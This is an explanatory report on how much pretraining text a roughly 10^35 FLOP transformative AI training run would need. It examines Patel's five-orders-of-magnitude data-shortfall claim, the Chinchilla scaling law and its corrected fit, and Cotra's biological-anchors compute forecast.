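# How much more training data a transformative AI model would need than developers have

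## The claim that training data fall five orders of magnitude short

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters who try to date its arrival often begin by estimating how much computation its training would take, and some put that at about 10^34 to 10^35 arithmetic operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train the model Grok 4. The forecast run would be 20 million to 200 million times larger.

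Training also requires data, which for language models is mostly text that people have written. The best-known rule for training them efficiently bases the amount of text on the amount of computation. Under that rule, a run of 10^35 operations needs hundreds of quadrillions of words and word fragments (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion), while the largest training datasets of 2024 held about ten trillion. One of the speakers in a December 2023 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts the shortfall at a factor of 100,000. The size of the shortfall, and whether developers can get around it, depend on several assumptions that this figure doesn't show.

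### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes pretraining as the first and most compute-intensive stage of training. It occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. During pretraining, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program compares this prediction with the piece that follows and adjusts the model's parameters to give that piece a slightly higher probability. The size of the error is called the loss. Nobody has to label the data, because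 the text already contains the correct answers, which is why developers can train on trillions of words and why they want more.

After pretraining, developers refine the model in post-training, either on smaller, chosen sets of examples or by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. The shortage argument applies only to pretraining. That restriction matters more now than it did in 2023. According to Bengio and colleagues, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

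A token is a piece of text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that one token is about 0.8 of an English word, so ten trillion tokens come to about eight trillion words. They distinguish the size of a dataset from the number of tokens a model processes in training, which is larger if the developer makes several full passes (epochs) over the same text.

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Total computation is counted in FLOP, unlike a chip's speed, which is given in FLOP per second. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* puts training compute at 4 × 10^21 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Each step multiplied the compute by about 70, a little under two orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so three OOMs are a factor of 1,000 and five are a factor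 of 100,000.

Training a model on one token takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, loss is lowest for a given budget when model size and data grow about equally, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A training run that follows this split is called compute-optimal. The data it needs grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a budget a hundred times larger would train a model ten times larger on ten times more text.

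### Patel's Skeptic and Patel

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the question as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic first predicts that high-quality language data will run out within a year, then argues that even rough scaling curves imply that an AI reliable and smart enough to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 FLOP. The Skeptic treats writing papers as a minimum because an AI without that ability could not take over AI research and keep progress going once developers had no more room to scale. The Skeptic concludes directly from the FLOP figure that developers need "5 OOMs" more data than they seem to have.

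The Skeptic worries that people will hear this as "five times too little" and expect a couple of twofold improvements to close the gap. The Skeptic grants that more efficient algorithms, images and video, repeated epochs, and a better ordering of the training data would help. But these are one-off gains, and the scaling laws require data to grow exponentially along with compute.

The assumptions behind the number are in two footnotes. In one, Patel describes 10^35 FLOP as what it seems to take to scale up a current model until it can write something as long as a scientific manuscript that nobody could tell from a person's work. This is narrower than "the compute for transformative AI" because it covers only one ability, imitating human writing convincingly at great length, and one way of reaching it, making a 2023-style model bigger. The figure comes from a calculation that Matthew Barnett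 and Tamay Besiroglu published under the name Direct Approach.

In the other footnote, Patel says that the claim assumes Chinchilla scaling, which he explains roughly as taking half of the additional compute from data and half from parameters. "Half" must mean half of the orders of magnitude, as in the hundredfold example above. Patel adds that a developer could make up a slight data deficit by departing from the optimal split, but not a deficit of five orders of magnitude.

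The Believer does not dispute the arithmetic, but replies that models already do remarkably well after training on a scrape of the internet that is mostly irrelevant, with an objective, next-token prediction, that has little to do with the work people want from them. Given such easy progress, the Believer would not be surprised if synthetic data (training data that AI models produce) worked too. Patel also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who guessed that data "will not be a blocker" but gave no details. Villalobos and colleagues cite a separate statement from 2023, in which Amodei put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10%.

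Writing in the first person at the end, Patel gives a 70% probability to the view that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware together will produce artificial general intelligence by 2040, and 30% to the view that the Skeptic is right. Patel agrees with the Skeptic that if self-play and synthetic data fail, language models cannot get near the performance extrapolated from the scaling curves. The 70% therefore depends largely on finding a substitute for human text that works. Patel also says that this is an outsider's estimate, since the companies publish little of what they learn.

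### Where the five comes from

Patel does not show how 10^35 FLOP implies a data shortfall of five orders of magnitude. The reconstruction below uses other figures in the essay.

Later in the debate the Skeptic says that 10^35 FLOP is nine orders of magnitude above the biggest models of the day. The biggest was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which *Will scaling work?* puts at almost five times the compute of GPT-4. Five times GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP is 10^26, which is nine orders of magnitude below 10^35. Half of nine is 4.5, a factor of about 32,000. Measured from GPT-4 instead, the compute gap is a factor of 5 × 10^9, or 9.7 orders, and half of that is about 4.9, a factor of about 70,000. Both results round up to five.

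This derivation starts from a training run, not from an estimate of how much text exists, so the "data we seem to have" must be roughly the data that a GPT-4-scale run used. Working backwards gives the same answer. At 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal run of 10^35 FLOP would take about 5.8 × 10^17 tokens, or 580 quadrillion, and a hundred-thousandth of that is about 6 trillion. A compute-optimal run with GPT-4's compute would take about 8 trillion. According to leaked details in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked*, GPT-4 was actually trained on about 13 trillion, but that count includes repeated passes over the same text. The Skeptic's number therefore implies a supply of about 6 to 10 trillion tokens.

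The essay's Skeptic compares the text used to train existing models to what a person would take in over 20,000 years, and the text that further scaling would require to 2 billion years' worth. The second amount is exactly 100,000 times the first, so this comparison also uses existing models' data as the base.

Six to ten trillion tokens is far less than all the text available. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock of public text, after discounting low-quality material and allowing for several epochs, at around 400 trillion tokens, some 40 times the upper figure. The claimed shortfall of five orders of magnitude therefore depends on the Skeptic's opening prediction that good text was about to run out in 2024. If that was right, GPT-4 had already used nearly all the usable text, and the claim stands. If it was wrong, five orders of magnitude is the gap between the data GPT-4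 used and the data a much larger model would need, which is a weaker claim.

The estimated data gap also shrinks over time as the starting model gets bigger. With Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP as the base, the compute gap is 8.3 orders of magnitude, and the same halving gives a data gap of about 4.2. That reduction of most of an order of magnitude required no new source of text. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a run of 10^35 FLOP would still be about twelve years after Grok 4.

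### An earlier and smaller gap

Patel was not the first to compare a forecast of training needs with the supply of text. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had written an influential report that estimated the compute needed for transformative AI from biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) noted that in August 2022 Cotra moved the median date for transformative AI ten years earlier. A commenter on that update asked whether language models might run short of data first. The commenter read Cotra's report as implying that a transformative model would need a median of 22 trillion data points, while one estimate of the public text available for pretraining was 3.2 trillion tokens.

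That is a shortfall of about seven times, less than one order of magnitude. Sixteen months later the Skeptic's figure was 100,000 times. The estimated requirement had grown by a factor of about 26,000, from 22 trillion tokens to about 580 quadrillion, while the supply changed little by comparison, from 3.2 trillion to an implied 6 trillion or more. Part of the reason is that Cotra's report relied on results from 2020 under which data grow more slowly than model size, as N^0.8, and the Chinchilla result made the growth proportional. The commenter saw that this would raise the requirement and listed workarounds that people still discuss: developers can accept a more expensive run with less data than the optimum, and a model can learn from audio, video and human feedback as well as from text.

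### The argument in four premises

Neither Patel nor the commenter wrote the argument out in full. It needs four premises:

1. Training an AI capable enough to be transformative takes about 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP.
2. Developers will divide that compute between model size and data in the compute-optimal way, so that the data they need grow with the square root of the compute.
3. The stock of usable text is limited, and falls far short of what such a run would call for.
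4. Nothing else can adequately take the place of the missing text, whether that is a larger model trained on less data, synthetic data, other kinds of recording, or learning from feedback.

Errors in these premises affect the gap by different amounts. Because data grow with the square root of compute, a FLOP figure that is 100 times too high inflates the gap only tenfold, while an estimate of the text stock that is 100 times too low inflates it a hundredfold. A reader who doubts the Skeptic's number would therefore get further by questioning the 6 to 10 trillion tokens than by lowering the 10^35 by an order of magnitude. All the premises except the one about substitutes determine the size of the shortfall. A developer could accept them all and still proceed if generated data turned out to teach a model as much as human text does.

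The shortfall ranges from about one order of magnitude to more than five, depending on which version of these premises one accepts. It is about one if better algorithms replace much of the computation in the FLOP figure and developers can train on most of the usable public web. It exceeds five if hardware must perform all 10^35 operations and developers have at most the few trillion tokens that people thought were available in 2022.

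## How much data a compute-optimal training run uses

The second premise of the shortage argument is that, under the Chinchilla scaling law, a compute-optimal training run of 10^35 FLOP would use about 580 quadrillion tokens. That number comes from two formulas, one for a training run's loss and one for the computation it requires. Researchers fitted the loss formula to runs about ten trillion times smaller than the one in the forecast.

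### The loss law and the cost rule

To measure loss, the training program takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes minus its natural logarithm. An average loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper behind the Chinchilla law, proposed that the loss at the end of training depends on model size and data in this way:

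L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. The other five symbols are positive constants, which researchers estimate by training many models and finding the values that best fit their losses.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. With α and β both around 0.35, doubling either the number of parameters or the amount of text cuts the corresponding term by about a fifth. A/N^α and B/D^β together make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

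Training a model takes approximately C = 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as much compute, another 4 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues also counted the operations in detail for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their counts were within 10% of 6ND.

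### The optimal split

Under a budget C, the product ND must equal C/6, so a developer who wants 1% more tokens has to accept a model about 1% smaller. The extra tokens lower the data penalty by about β percent, and the smaller model raises the size penalty by about α percent. At the best split these two changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Replacing N with C/(6D) and solving for D gives

D = (βB/αA)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^b, with b = α/(α+β)

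The compute-optimal amount of data therefore grows as C^b, and model size as C^(1−b). If α and β are equal, b is 0.5, and data grow with the square root of compute. If α is larger than β, the size penalty shrinks faster with model size than the data penalty does with data, so data become the main constraint and b rises above 0.5.

With b at exactly 0.5 the ratio of tokens to parameters never changes, and the Chinchilla rule of thumb sets it at 20. Then N is D/20, the cost is 6D²/20, and the data requirement reduces to a shortcut:

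D = √(20C/6)

At GPT-4's compute it gives a model of about 410 billion parameters and 8.2 trillion tokens, within a factor of two of the leaked count. For the FLOP benchmark, the amount of compute that forecasters assume is enough for transformative AI, the same arithmetic gives:

- at 10^34 FLOP, √(3.3 × 10^34) = 1.8 × 10^17 tokens, for a model of 9 quadrillion parameters;
- at 10^35 FLOP, √(3.3 × 10^35) = 5.8 × 10^17 tokens, for a model of 29 quadrillion parameters.

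### How the rule of 20 replaced an earlier one

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule under which a developer with ten times more compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more tokens, which corresponds to a b of 0.27. Developers followed this rule. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each, or one to two tokens per parameter.

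Under Kaplan's rule, there would be hardly any data shortage. If training data grows as compute to the power of 0.27, starting from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a run of 10^35 FLOP needs about 390 trillion tokens (own calculation). Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock of public text at almost the same amount, 400 trillion tokens. The model would have about 43 quintillion parameters. Switching from Kaplan's exponent to Chinchilla's adds about three orders of magnitude to the estimated gap.

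Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the older result partly to Kaplan's method. Kaplan's team gave every model the same training schedule, a plan for taking smaller steps as training goes on, and used losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. A model stopped in the middle of a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule was planned to end there, so this method made short runs look less effective than they are. Many of the models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives much the same explanation. At 10^21 FLOP, Hoffmann's team trained a model with 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size Kaplan's rule recommended, and one with 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

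Their own evidence came from over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the optimal split in three ways:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each, found the run with the lowest loss at every level of compute, and fitted a line through those winners. This gave b = 0.50.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, varied the model size within each, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. This gave b = 0.51.
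3. They fitted the five constants of the loss law to all the runs at once. This gave b = 0.54.

DeepMind tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and over four times its training data, and used about the same compute. It answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style tests in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. Some of that gain may have come from a better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Chinchilla's training run is the source of the often-quoted ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

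*Agentic Large Language Models* points out that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often make it smaller and train it on far more text, because a small model costs less to run. But the largest models in leading families are still often trained near the compute-optimal split, according to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

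### What went wrong in the third fit

The three methods should give similar answers, and they nearly do over the range of the experiments, but they diverge for larger models. In the tables of Hoffmann and colleagues, a compute-optimal training run for a model of 10 trillion parameters uses 216 trillion tokens by the first method and 1,425 trillion by the third.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the disagreement to mistakes in the third fit. The DeepMind team had not released its data, so the Epoch AI researchers rebuilt it from a figure in DeepMind's paper, using the position and colour of each dot in the graphics file. They recovered 245 runs, dropped five outliers, and got different constants when they fitted the loss law to the rest.

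| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| b = α/(α+β) | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Tokens at 10^34 FLOP (own calculation) | 8.8 × 10^17 | 1.3 × 10^17 |
| Tokens at 10^35 FLOP (own calculation) | 3.1 × 10^18 | 4.0 × 10^17 |

One fault was that the published paper rounded β to 0.28, while a comment in its source files had 0.2849. On a dataset of 100 billion tokens, that difference inflates the data penalty by about 13%. The other fault, which the original team confirmed, was that the paper's fitting program averaged the errors over all runs when it should have summed them. Averaging made the errors so small that the program stopped before it had found the best values. The early stop also explains why the paper reported an implausibly narrow interval for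 the exponent b, from 0.542 to 0.543. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval that narrow would require some 600,000 training runs.

The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with the first two methods and with the model DeepMind built. The corrected law also explains why Chinchilla beat Gopher, which had far too little training text for its size. Gopher's data penalty is 0.132 and its size penalty is 0.050, while Chinchilla's are nearly balanced at 0.075 and 0.082. Chinchilla's total reducible loss is about 14% lower (own calculation).

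The replication strengthens the case for the rule of 20, at least near the scale of the experiments, but the rule is less certain at larger scales. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with their fit. At fixed compute, the number of training tokens grows with the square root of that ratio, so a run of 10^26 FLOP could need between 8 trillion and 26 trillion tokens.

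*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) also checked the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts. The Chinchilla paper lists 50 models with their dimensions, and a standard formula gives a different parameter count from the reported one for every model. The difference averages 7.4% and reaches 15.2%. The compute-optimal ratio still stayed near 20 training tokens per parameter with either set of counts.

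They then deliberately distorted the counts to see what would break the rule. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio, but it stayed constant across budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count, or exaggerating the difference between small and large models, made the ratio rise or fall with compute. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can go on relying on Chinchilla, which seems right for a run a few orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. A forecast for 10^35 FLOP depends much more on whether the ratio drifts, as it did under some of their distortions. Such errors occur in practice. The paper cites earlier work in which counting the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers) raised the estimate of α from 0.135 to 0.366.

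### Thirteen orders of magnitude

The Chinchilla runs span about four orders of magnitude of compute, from 1.4 × 10^18 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The forecast extrapolates another thirteen orders of magnitude, to 10^35 FLOP. Over that distance, each 0.01 added to the exponent b raises the token requirement by more than a third.

Published exponents differ by much more than 0.01. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024), a post, lists 0.47 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, 0.50 to 0.54 from the Chinchilla paper, 0.53 from Meta's report on Llama 3, and about 0.59 from a plot by the AI company Imbue. All these experiments agree fairly well at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, where the best split is close to 20 tokens per parameter, or 5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. A run of 10^35 FLOP uses 3.3 × 10^13 times as much compute, so it needs 10^11 × (3.3 × 10^13)^b tokens, where b is the exponent.

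| Experiments | b | Largest run fitted (FLOP) | Tokens at 10^34 FLOP | Tokens at 10^35 FLOP | Tokens per parameter at 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 3 × 10^20 | 7.7 × 10^16 | 2.3 × 10^17 | 3 |
| Chinchilla, first method | 0.50 | about 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 5.8 × 10^17 | 20 |
| Llama 3 | 0.53 | 10^22 | 4.3 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 130 |
| Chinchilla, third method | 0.54 | about 10^22 | 5.8 × 10^17 | 2.0 × 10^18 | 240 |
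| Imbue | 0.59 | 3 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 9.5 × 10^18 | 5,400 |

The token columns and the last column are this report's calculations. The results for Chinchilla's third method are lower here than in the earlier table because this calculation starts from 20 tokens per parameter and uses a rounded exponent.

The requirement at 10^35 FLOP ranges from about 2 × 10^17 to 10^19 tokens, a spread of about 40 times. The estimate of 5.8 × 10^17 is near the bottom of that range, and most of the others are higher. The Imbue row is the weakest because its exponent comes from a ratio read off a plot that covers two orders of magnitude of compute. It also reaches 5,400 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla runs never exceeded 341. Even though *Musings on Text Data Wall* stops well short of 10^35 FLOP, it concludes that the best ratio at higher compute could be anywhere from 20 to 200.

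Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the training text. DeepSeek measured b on three datasets and got 0.42, 0.48 and 0.55, according to the list Czech and colleagues compiled. From the same starting point, those exponents give 5 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^18 tokens at 10^35 FLOP, which covers most of the table's range and extends below it. Besiroglu and colleagues report DeepSeek's explanation that models trained on better text need fewer tokens per parameter. Chinchilla's second method also gave exponents that varied by dataset, with 0.47 on computer code and 0.50 on a web dataset.

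### Fitting bias and the shape of the law

The curve-fitting method matters too. Llama 3's exponent comes from the second Chinchilla method, which fits parabolas, and Czech and colleagues show that this method has a built-in bias. At a fixed budget, loss plotted against the logarithm of model size is only approximately a parabola. If α equals β, the curve is symmetric and the fitted minimum is still correct, but otherwise it misses the true optimum. A worse problem arises when experimenters guess the best model size badly and place their test models to one side of it. If the misplacement grows with the budget, the exponent itself is wrong, and the error grows the further researchers extrapolate.

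They extracted the individual runs from a figure in the Llama 3 report and refitted them. The parabola method reproduced Meta's exponent, but compared with a direct fit of the full loss law, it overstated the best number of tokens by about 60% at the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Llama 3 row is therefore probably too high. The two methods nearly agreed once they filtered out the badly placed runs. To check their software, they also refitted the Chinchilla runs below 10^21 FLOP and got a b of 0.43 to 0.44, while earlier fits to the same set of experiments gave 0.54 and 0.49.

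Training more models at the rule-of-thumb ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would not show whether 20 is still the best ratio. When every run uses the same ratio, the size penalty and the data penalty shrink together, and no fit can separate their contributions to the improvement. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* and derive a test for whether a set of runs varies the ratio enough. Of 24 published designs, 13 fail the test, while the original Chinchilla design passes. They also trained about 1,900 small models, and fits to designs with more varied ratios predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of comparisons. Those models had at most 77 million parameters, but the proof doesn't depend on scale.

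The form of the law is also disputed. The Chinchilla formula adds the two penalties, which implies that extra data help a small model as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, using 404 runs from an earlier project called Farseer. They found that extra data help larger models more. Their version raises the sum of the two penalties to a power, which they estimate at 0.31 to 0.45 on their two main sets of runs. The formula for the optimal split stays the same, but the fitted constants change, and so does the recommendation. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly GPT-4's compute, the Chinchilla form fitted to the Farseer runs gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter. The new form gives 20 to 40, as do two estimates that assume no formula.

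On the Farseer runs, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute grows, which would lower the data requirement at 10^35 FLOP. On runs that Videau and colleagues trained themselves, it rises. They conclude that the direction depends on the data and the architecture, so their work offers no general correction to the 580 quadrillion figure. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the two penalties interact only weakly and the new form predicts no better than the old. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes a theory in which α and β are both one third, which makes b exactly 0.5 and keeps the ratio constant. Its test data also include the Farseer runs, where the optimal model size appears to grow as the square root of compute, which implies a constant ratio rather than the falling one that Videau and colleagues found.

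If the scaling law holds, a compute-optimal run at 10^35 FLOP has almost no reducible loss left, so the "best" split between parameters and data is the minimum of a nearly flat curve. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the reducible loss falls from about 0.08 at GPT-4's scale to 0.0016 (own calculation) at 10^35 FLOP. The standard error on E, the irreducible loss, is 0.03, about twenty times the reducible loss at 10^35 FLOP. Czech and colleagues note that once the loss reaches E, all splits work equally well and the extrapolation stops being useful.

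The floor may be much lower than that, however. For the Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues estimate E at 0.45 with the Chinchilla form and 0.03 with their own. They do not take the lower estimate as proof that there is no floor, because no run in the collection is large enough to show where the loss levels off.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many leading models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. N could then mean either the total number of parameters or the much smaller number that are active for any one token. Compute depends on the active parameters. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) uses the usual approximation of 6 FLOP per token for each active parameter, so C = 6ND still applies if N counts only those.

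It is less clear whether the rule of 20 carries over to mixture-of-experts models. The theory in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives them the same data exponent as ordinary models, again measuring model size in active parameters. In the Tencent study *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) fitted 446 runs and concluded that laws for ordinary models do not apply. In their formula, the loss depends on total parameters, active parameters and the number of experts. They checked it only up to 9 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, one-fourteenth of the text used to train Chinchilla.

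Inactive parameters can lower the loss without adding to training compute, which would tend to make it best to use fewer active parameters and more text for a given compute budget. The effect on total data is modest, because the number of tokens grows with the square root of the ratio of tokens to active parameters. At 60 tokens per active parameter, three times the Chinchilla figure, a run of 10^35 FLOP would need 10^18 tokens instead of 5.8 × 10^17.

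## Where the figure of 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP comes from

The figure of 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP comes from two forecasts. One, from 2020, estimates how large a neural network would have to be to match the power of the human brain and how much computation its training would take. The other, from 2023, extends the Chinchilla law to the point where a reader could no longer tell a language model's writing from a scientist's. Their central estimates, about 3 × 10^34 and 6 × 10^34 FLOP, are close even though the methods share almost no assumptions. But both depend on inputs that nobody has measured, and a modest change in one of them shifts the result by several orders of magnitude. The 2023 forecast also used faulty constants from the original Chinchilla paper, and correcting them lowers its estimate to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP.

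### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so Cotra looked for amounts of computation in biology that might be comparable, and called them anchors. The main line of reasoning goes from a brain to a training run in four steps:

1. A human brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as many, 10^16, because the network designs of 2020 seemed somewhat less efficient than brains.
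2. A neural network performs about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, and a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. The second range comes from how often synapses (the connections between brain cells) fire, how fast people speak and read, and how fast they react. Together the two ranges allow 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra takes about 30, which gives a model of 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
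3. The number of data points that the model needs grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, the pre-Chinchilla assumption.
4. Multiplying the number of data points by the computation that each one takes gives the training compute.

As a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × N^0.8)

F is the FLOP the model uses per second of experience, N is its number of parameters, and K is a constant. The expression in brackets is the number of data points. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience the model has to go through before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. The horizon is one word for a model that predicts the next word, and two years for a model that spends two years on a proof and gets one grade at the end. Cotra measures H in "subjective" seconds, where one subjective second is the time it takes the model to take in as much as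 a person does in a second.

Cotra was most uncertain about H and considered every value from one second to several years plausible. The report therefore uses three anchors for a brain-sized network, each with a different horizon, and three more that estimate FLOP in other ways. Each anchor's weight is the probability Cotra gives to its being about right.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Median FLOP | Weight |
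|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32, raised about a thousandfold | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
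| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

The weights imply an overall median of roughly 3 × 10^34 FLOP (own calculation). The three anchors that require the least compute hold 35% of the probability, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%, so the halfway point falls close to the medium-horizon anchor's own median. This is approximate because the anchors' distributions overlap. In a later summary of Cotra's report, Epoch AI lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, but the halfway point still falls within the medium-horizon anchor.

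Some of these numbers are rough. The evolution anchor, for example, assumes that about 10^21 creatures with tiny nervous systems were alive at any time, each computing at about 10^4 FLOP per second, for 10^16 seconds. Cotra uses it mainly as an upper bound, because machine learning seems to need far less computation than evolution did. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play the video game StarCraft with about 10^23 FLOP, which is less than evolution used in one second by Cotra's figures. Cotra also removed the probability that some anchors gave to amounts below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability they gave to amounts between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, because if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already.

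### How long the horizon has to be

The median is this high because Cotra also gave weight to longer horizons. If she had given all the weight to the short-horizon anchor, the estimate would be 10^31 FLOP, three and a half orders of magnitude lower.

The argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person would read in about 3,000 years, and in 2020 it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Cotra expects that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as fast as people do, and doubts that researchers could write a learning algorithm that efficient by hand. Otherwise, they would have to train the ability to learn. Evolution produced that ability in animals over generations that lasted months or years, so a training program might need trials of similar length to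 tell a better learner from a worse one.

However, developers may not have to wait for the final outcome. A person can immediately judge whether an action is likely to work out well, as when adults praise children for doing homework that pays off years later. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, and skills from short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty minutes.

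A realistic training run would probably mix lessons of many lengths, and their average length is very hard to guess. In one model Cotra tried, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest lessons, the same share of what is left goes to lessons ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average length is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, rejects the shortest horizon because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. It also rejects the longest, because people can split most projects into pieces that take less than a year. It argues that the choice hardly matters, since a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days is close to the weighted average. The retrospective concludes that the anchors have held up well and attributes the Bio Anchors report's late forecast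 date mainly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. However, that conclusion rests partly on an impression of how far AI still has to go, and nobody has measured the compute requirement to check it.

The retrospective also treats the length of the tasks a model can do as the length of the training tasks it needs, but the two can differ. Language models are pretrained mostly on next-token prediction, which has about the shortest horizon possible. If they can then do hours of useful work, that is some evidence that training on short tasks carries over to long ones, which favours the 10^31 anchor. The evidence isn't conclusive, because post-training also gives these models feedback on longer tasks.

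Researchers could in principle settle the question by training models on one concrete task with feedback at several different intervals. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* raises this possibility but concludes that the hypothesis is hard to use for numerical predictions of training compute, even if it is useful as a qualitative guide.

### Why Cotra's data points are not tokens

The commenter who compared Cotra's requirement with the supply of text in 2022 estimated the requirement at 22 trillion data points. Dividing the short-horizon median by the computation per data point gives about 30 trillion (own calculation: 10^31 / (10^16 × 32 seconds)). But a data point here is one effective horizon of experience, which is a single token only at the very shortest horizon.

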